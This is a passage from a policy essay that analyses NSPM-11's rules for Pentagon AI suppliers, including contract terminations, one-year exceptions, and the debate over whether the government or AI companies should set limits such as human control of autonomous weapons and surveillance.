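The rule on modifications could protect human judgment by keeping operators' knowledge of the system accurate. Operators learn how a system behaves and where it tends to fail, and an unannounced update could make that knowledge wrong. Requiring approval gives the Pentagon time to retest the model and warn its users, but it could also delay an urgent correction if the supplier discovers a dangerous fault during a war.

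Section 3(b) adds a penalty by requiring agency heads to direct the termination of contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a company could not avoid it by supplying its model through a larger firm. Agencies can terminate either for default, when the supplier has failed to perform, or for convenience, which federal contracts commonly allow even when the supplier has done nothing wrong.

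NSPM-11 does not define a "pattern of conduct". A company that switched off its software during two operations would surely have shown one. Asking for the same limit in several negotiations is a less clear case. The government could call those requests an unnecessary barrier to adoption, which the memorandum requires agencies to eliminate. The company could reply that NSPM-11 also requires reliable and controllable AI, and that refusing to sell a model for a task it performs badly supports that policy. Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's four pillars to become contract requirements, so individual contract clauses might gradually settle the question.

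Agency heads may set up a process for granting exceptions of up to a year when a relationship is necessary for national security, for example because of an operational need or a testing arrangement. They must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. A supplier that the military cannot replace quickly therefore has some bargaining power, but it would have to use it again each year.

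### Who should set the limits?

The government's main argument is about democratic accountability. NSPM-11 bases trust in the armed forces on a chain of accountability that runs "from our democratic process through civilian and military leadership" to the people who carry out the mission. Voters can replace a president and Congress can question a general, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. In February 2026 the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the Department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

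Vinh Nguyen notes in Nguyen and Horowitz that national security agencies now run on AI infrastructure they do not own, and that the United States "cannot easily walk away from" the technology. A commander could lose troops if targeting software stopped working in the middle of a battle because a company disapproved of the operation.

The suppliers' best argument is about reliability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that current AI models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and would endanger troops and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might eventually be critical to national defense, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable. On this view, the limit resembles the maximum load that a manufacturer sets for a crane, because the company that built the model has seen it fail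 in ways that the customer may not discover until after a fatal accident.

The government has the better case against letting a supplier interrupt an operation, but that is a weak reason to refuse every limit, because a restriction both sides accept before the contract begins does not let the company do so. And if Parnell described the Pentagon's intentions accurately, a narrow promise about weapons that operate without human involvement would have constrained the Pentagon little at the time.

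The suppliers' argument about reliability works for autonomous weapons but not for surveillance, where a more reliable model could make the harm worse. It also weakens as models improve. A company that objects only because the model is unreliable should be willing to drop its objection once the model passes demanding tests, and the Pentagon should be willing to accept the limit until then.

The democratic argument supports legislation over contracts, but it does not support leaving the matter to the Pentagon, because members of Congress are elected too. A statute would bind every supplier and every later Secretary. OpenAI's terms cover only OpenAI's models, so the Pentagon can buy from another company that does not insist on human control.

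Independent testers could at least measure reliability. NSPM-11 calls for an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. Its results could show whether a model identifies targets well enough to work without a person's approval, so neither the Pentagon nor the supplier would have to rely on the other's claims.
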